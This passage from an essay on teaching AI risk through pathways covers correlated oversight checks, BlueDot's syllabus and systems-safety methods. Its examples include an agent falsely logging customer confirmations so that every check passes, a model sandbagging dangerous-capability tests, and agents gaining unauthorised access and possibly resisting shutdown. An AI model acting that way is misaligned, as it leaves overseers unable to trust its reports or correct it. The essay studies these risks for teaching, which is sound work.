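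Now suppose that in 5% of false closures the agent writes "customer confirmed" in its notes, and all three checks trust the notes. Each check still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining closures, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10. If those other misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050

or about 5%. That is 15 of the 300, and 50 times the share in the first case. Nobody could see the difference from the checks' separate records, because each one misses 10% in both cases.

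The shared cause also changes which repairs are worth paying for.

| Repair | False closures that still get through, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Halve each check's other misses | 15 |
| Add a fourth check of the same kind, which also trusts the notes | 15 |
| Retrain the agent so that it writes the false note half as often | 7 or 8 |
| Phone every customer, with an independent 10% miss rate | 1 or 2 |

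Students need the system-level view to find the checks and see what information each one depends on. Without it, they might not think of phoning the customers. They also need the agent-level view to ask whether one learned behaviour could defeat all the checks. If they don't ask, they might add a fourth check that provides almost no extra protection.

Even testing the checks together requires both the system-level and agent-level views. If staff plant 200 false closures and write the notes themselves, the notes won't contain the agent's false confirmation, and the checks will look independent. The company has to use closures that the agent handled and ask the customers which problems continued. In a sample of 200 false closures by the agent, about 10 should have passed all three checks.

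Engineers have seen similar failures in machines. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft batteries whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to remove smoke, but the battery malfunction that produced the smoke also shut down the unit that powered the system.

The same reasoning applies to BlueDot's three layers. Suppose a model learns to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. A regulator who relies on those tests may allow further training, the developer may choose safeguards meant for a weaker model, and public authorities may see no reason to prepare. Students could place a barrier on every step of the pathway and still miss that all the barriers depend on the same tests.

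### Do pathways keep a course coherent?

Supporters can argue that every reading has a purpose when all the readings address the same harm. A student who has read about a treaty and a monitoring technique can ask which step toward the harm each would block, and whether one would still work if the other failed. The oil and gas engineer who reviewed Intro to ML Safety never saw STAMP applied after its first lecture, but students in a pathway course could apply it to the same chain of steps every week.

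Building a course around risk pathways seems to have an advantage over teaching separate modules, but nobody appears to have tested whether students on such a course can connect the system-level and agent-level views. BlueDot says that students will leave with an opinion on which threats matter and with concrete next steps, though they could do so without connecting the two views.

The layers can also become separate modules. For the first layer, the required readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* were an open letter calling for an international treaty and a chapter called "The Project" from *Situational Awareness*. For the third, BlueDot required only an essay on defensive technology. When it announced the courses, BlueDot also matched specialists to layers, with treaty negotiators for prevention and interpretability researchers for detection. A student could easily use policy terms for one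 layer and technical terms for another without ever using both for the same step.

One solution is to require an agent-level and a system-level question for every step. Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to diagnose faults in its network.

| Step | Agent-level question | System-level question |
|---|---|---|
| The agent diagnoses faults better than most engineers | Which kinds of fault did its developers test? | Who decides how much work it gets? |
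| Engineers approve its diagnoses without checking | Does it sound just as confident when it is wrong? | How much time do engineers have for each fault? |
| A storm causes faults that nobody has seen before | What does it do with unfamiliar readings? | Who can still diagnose a fault without it? |
| Crews repair the wrong equipment and the blackout spreads | Would every copy of the agent make the same mistake? | Do neighbouring companies use the same agent? |

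Students could still fill in the two columns separately, so most of the marks should go to links between them. In the last row, for example, the neighbouring companies may be unable to help during the storm if they use the same agent and every copy makes the same mistake. A student who sees this might recommend that at least one neighbour keep a different system.

Another objection is that a chain leaves out feedback and slow change. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysing events as a chain works only if each event depends directly on its neighbours, without feedback loops or other indirect effects. The blackout pathway doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the company's 20 engineers used to diagnose 200 faults a year, or ten each, and the agent now handles 190 of them. Each engineer then diagnoses a fault about once every two years. As the engineers lose practice, the agent looks better by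 comparison, so the company gives it more of the remaining work and the engineers get even less practice. This happens gradually, so no single event would look like the start of a disaster.

Chin classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear for this kind of reason and suggests STPA for such risks. As a precedent, he describes the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in value. The move to automated trading that led to the crash had taken years.

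Students can partly meet this objection by drawing the chain first and then adding arrows that run backwards, such as one from the engineers' lost practice to the company's decision to give the agent more work. They can then no longer calculate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, because the steps affect one another, but they can still ask who would notice the loop and who could interrupt it. In this example, the company could interrupt it by reserving 40 faults a year for the engineers to handle.

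The choice of pathways also reflects the instructor's view of which risks matter. BlueDot tells applicants that AGI Strategy doesn't cover biased hiring tools, fairness metrics or the full range of AI's current social effects. Chin chose six risks partly because people often discuss them. One of the six is environmental damage, which has no unit of its own in either version of the BlueDot course.

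The choice of pathway can tilt a course towards the agent-level or system-level view. For a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, Chin places most of the safeguards in the development of the model. For gradual loss of control, most come later, in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their jobs, because people want the capable AI that starts the chain. An instructor who taught only the takeover pathway might leave students thinking that organizations and institutions matter much less than models.

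BlueDot is open about the fact that its syllabus leaves things out. The earlier version also included a lesson on prioritizing the pathways, although the four pathways were already fixed. An instructor could go further and have each group propose a fifth pathway, then argue that it should replace one of the four. A group that proposed wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition would have to compare a smaller harm that has already happened with a larger one that may never happen.

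Finally, a diagram can make guesses look like facts, since every arrow looks the same. Chin's pathway for a sudden takeover comes from a work of fiction, and he acknowledges that some readers may find it unrealistic. Adding detail can make a pathway more convincing, but each extra step makes that pathway less likely. If a pathway has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The total risk of the harm may be higher, because other pathways could also lead to it.

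Students can label each arrow "observed", "disputed" or "guess", and name the evidence for the first two. In the biological pathway, the claim that language models alone give an attacker much extra help would be "disputed", because Chin cites research on both sides. In a loss-of-control pathway, the step in which agents gain access that nobody gave them would be "observed", because it happened at Hugging Face. The step in which agents keep that access after their developer tries to shut them down would still be a "guess".
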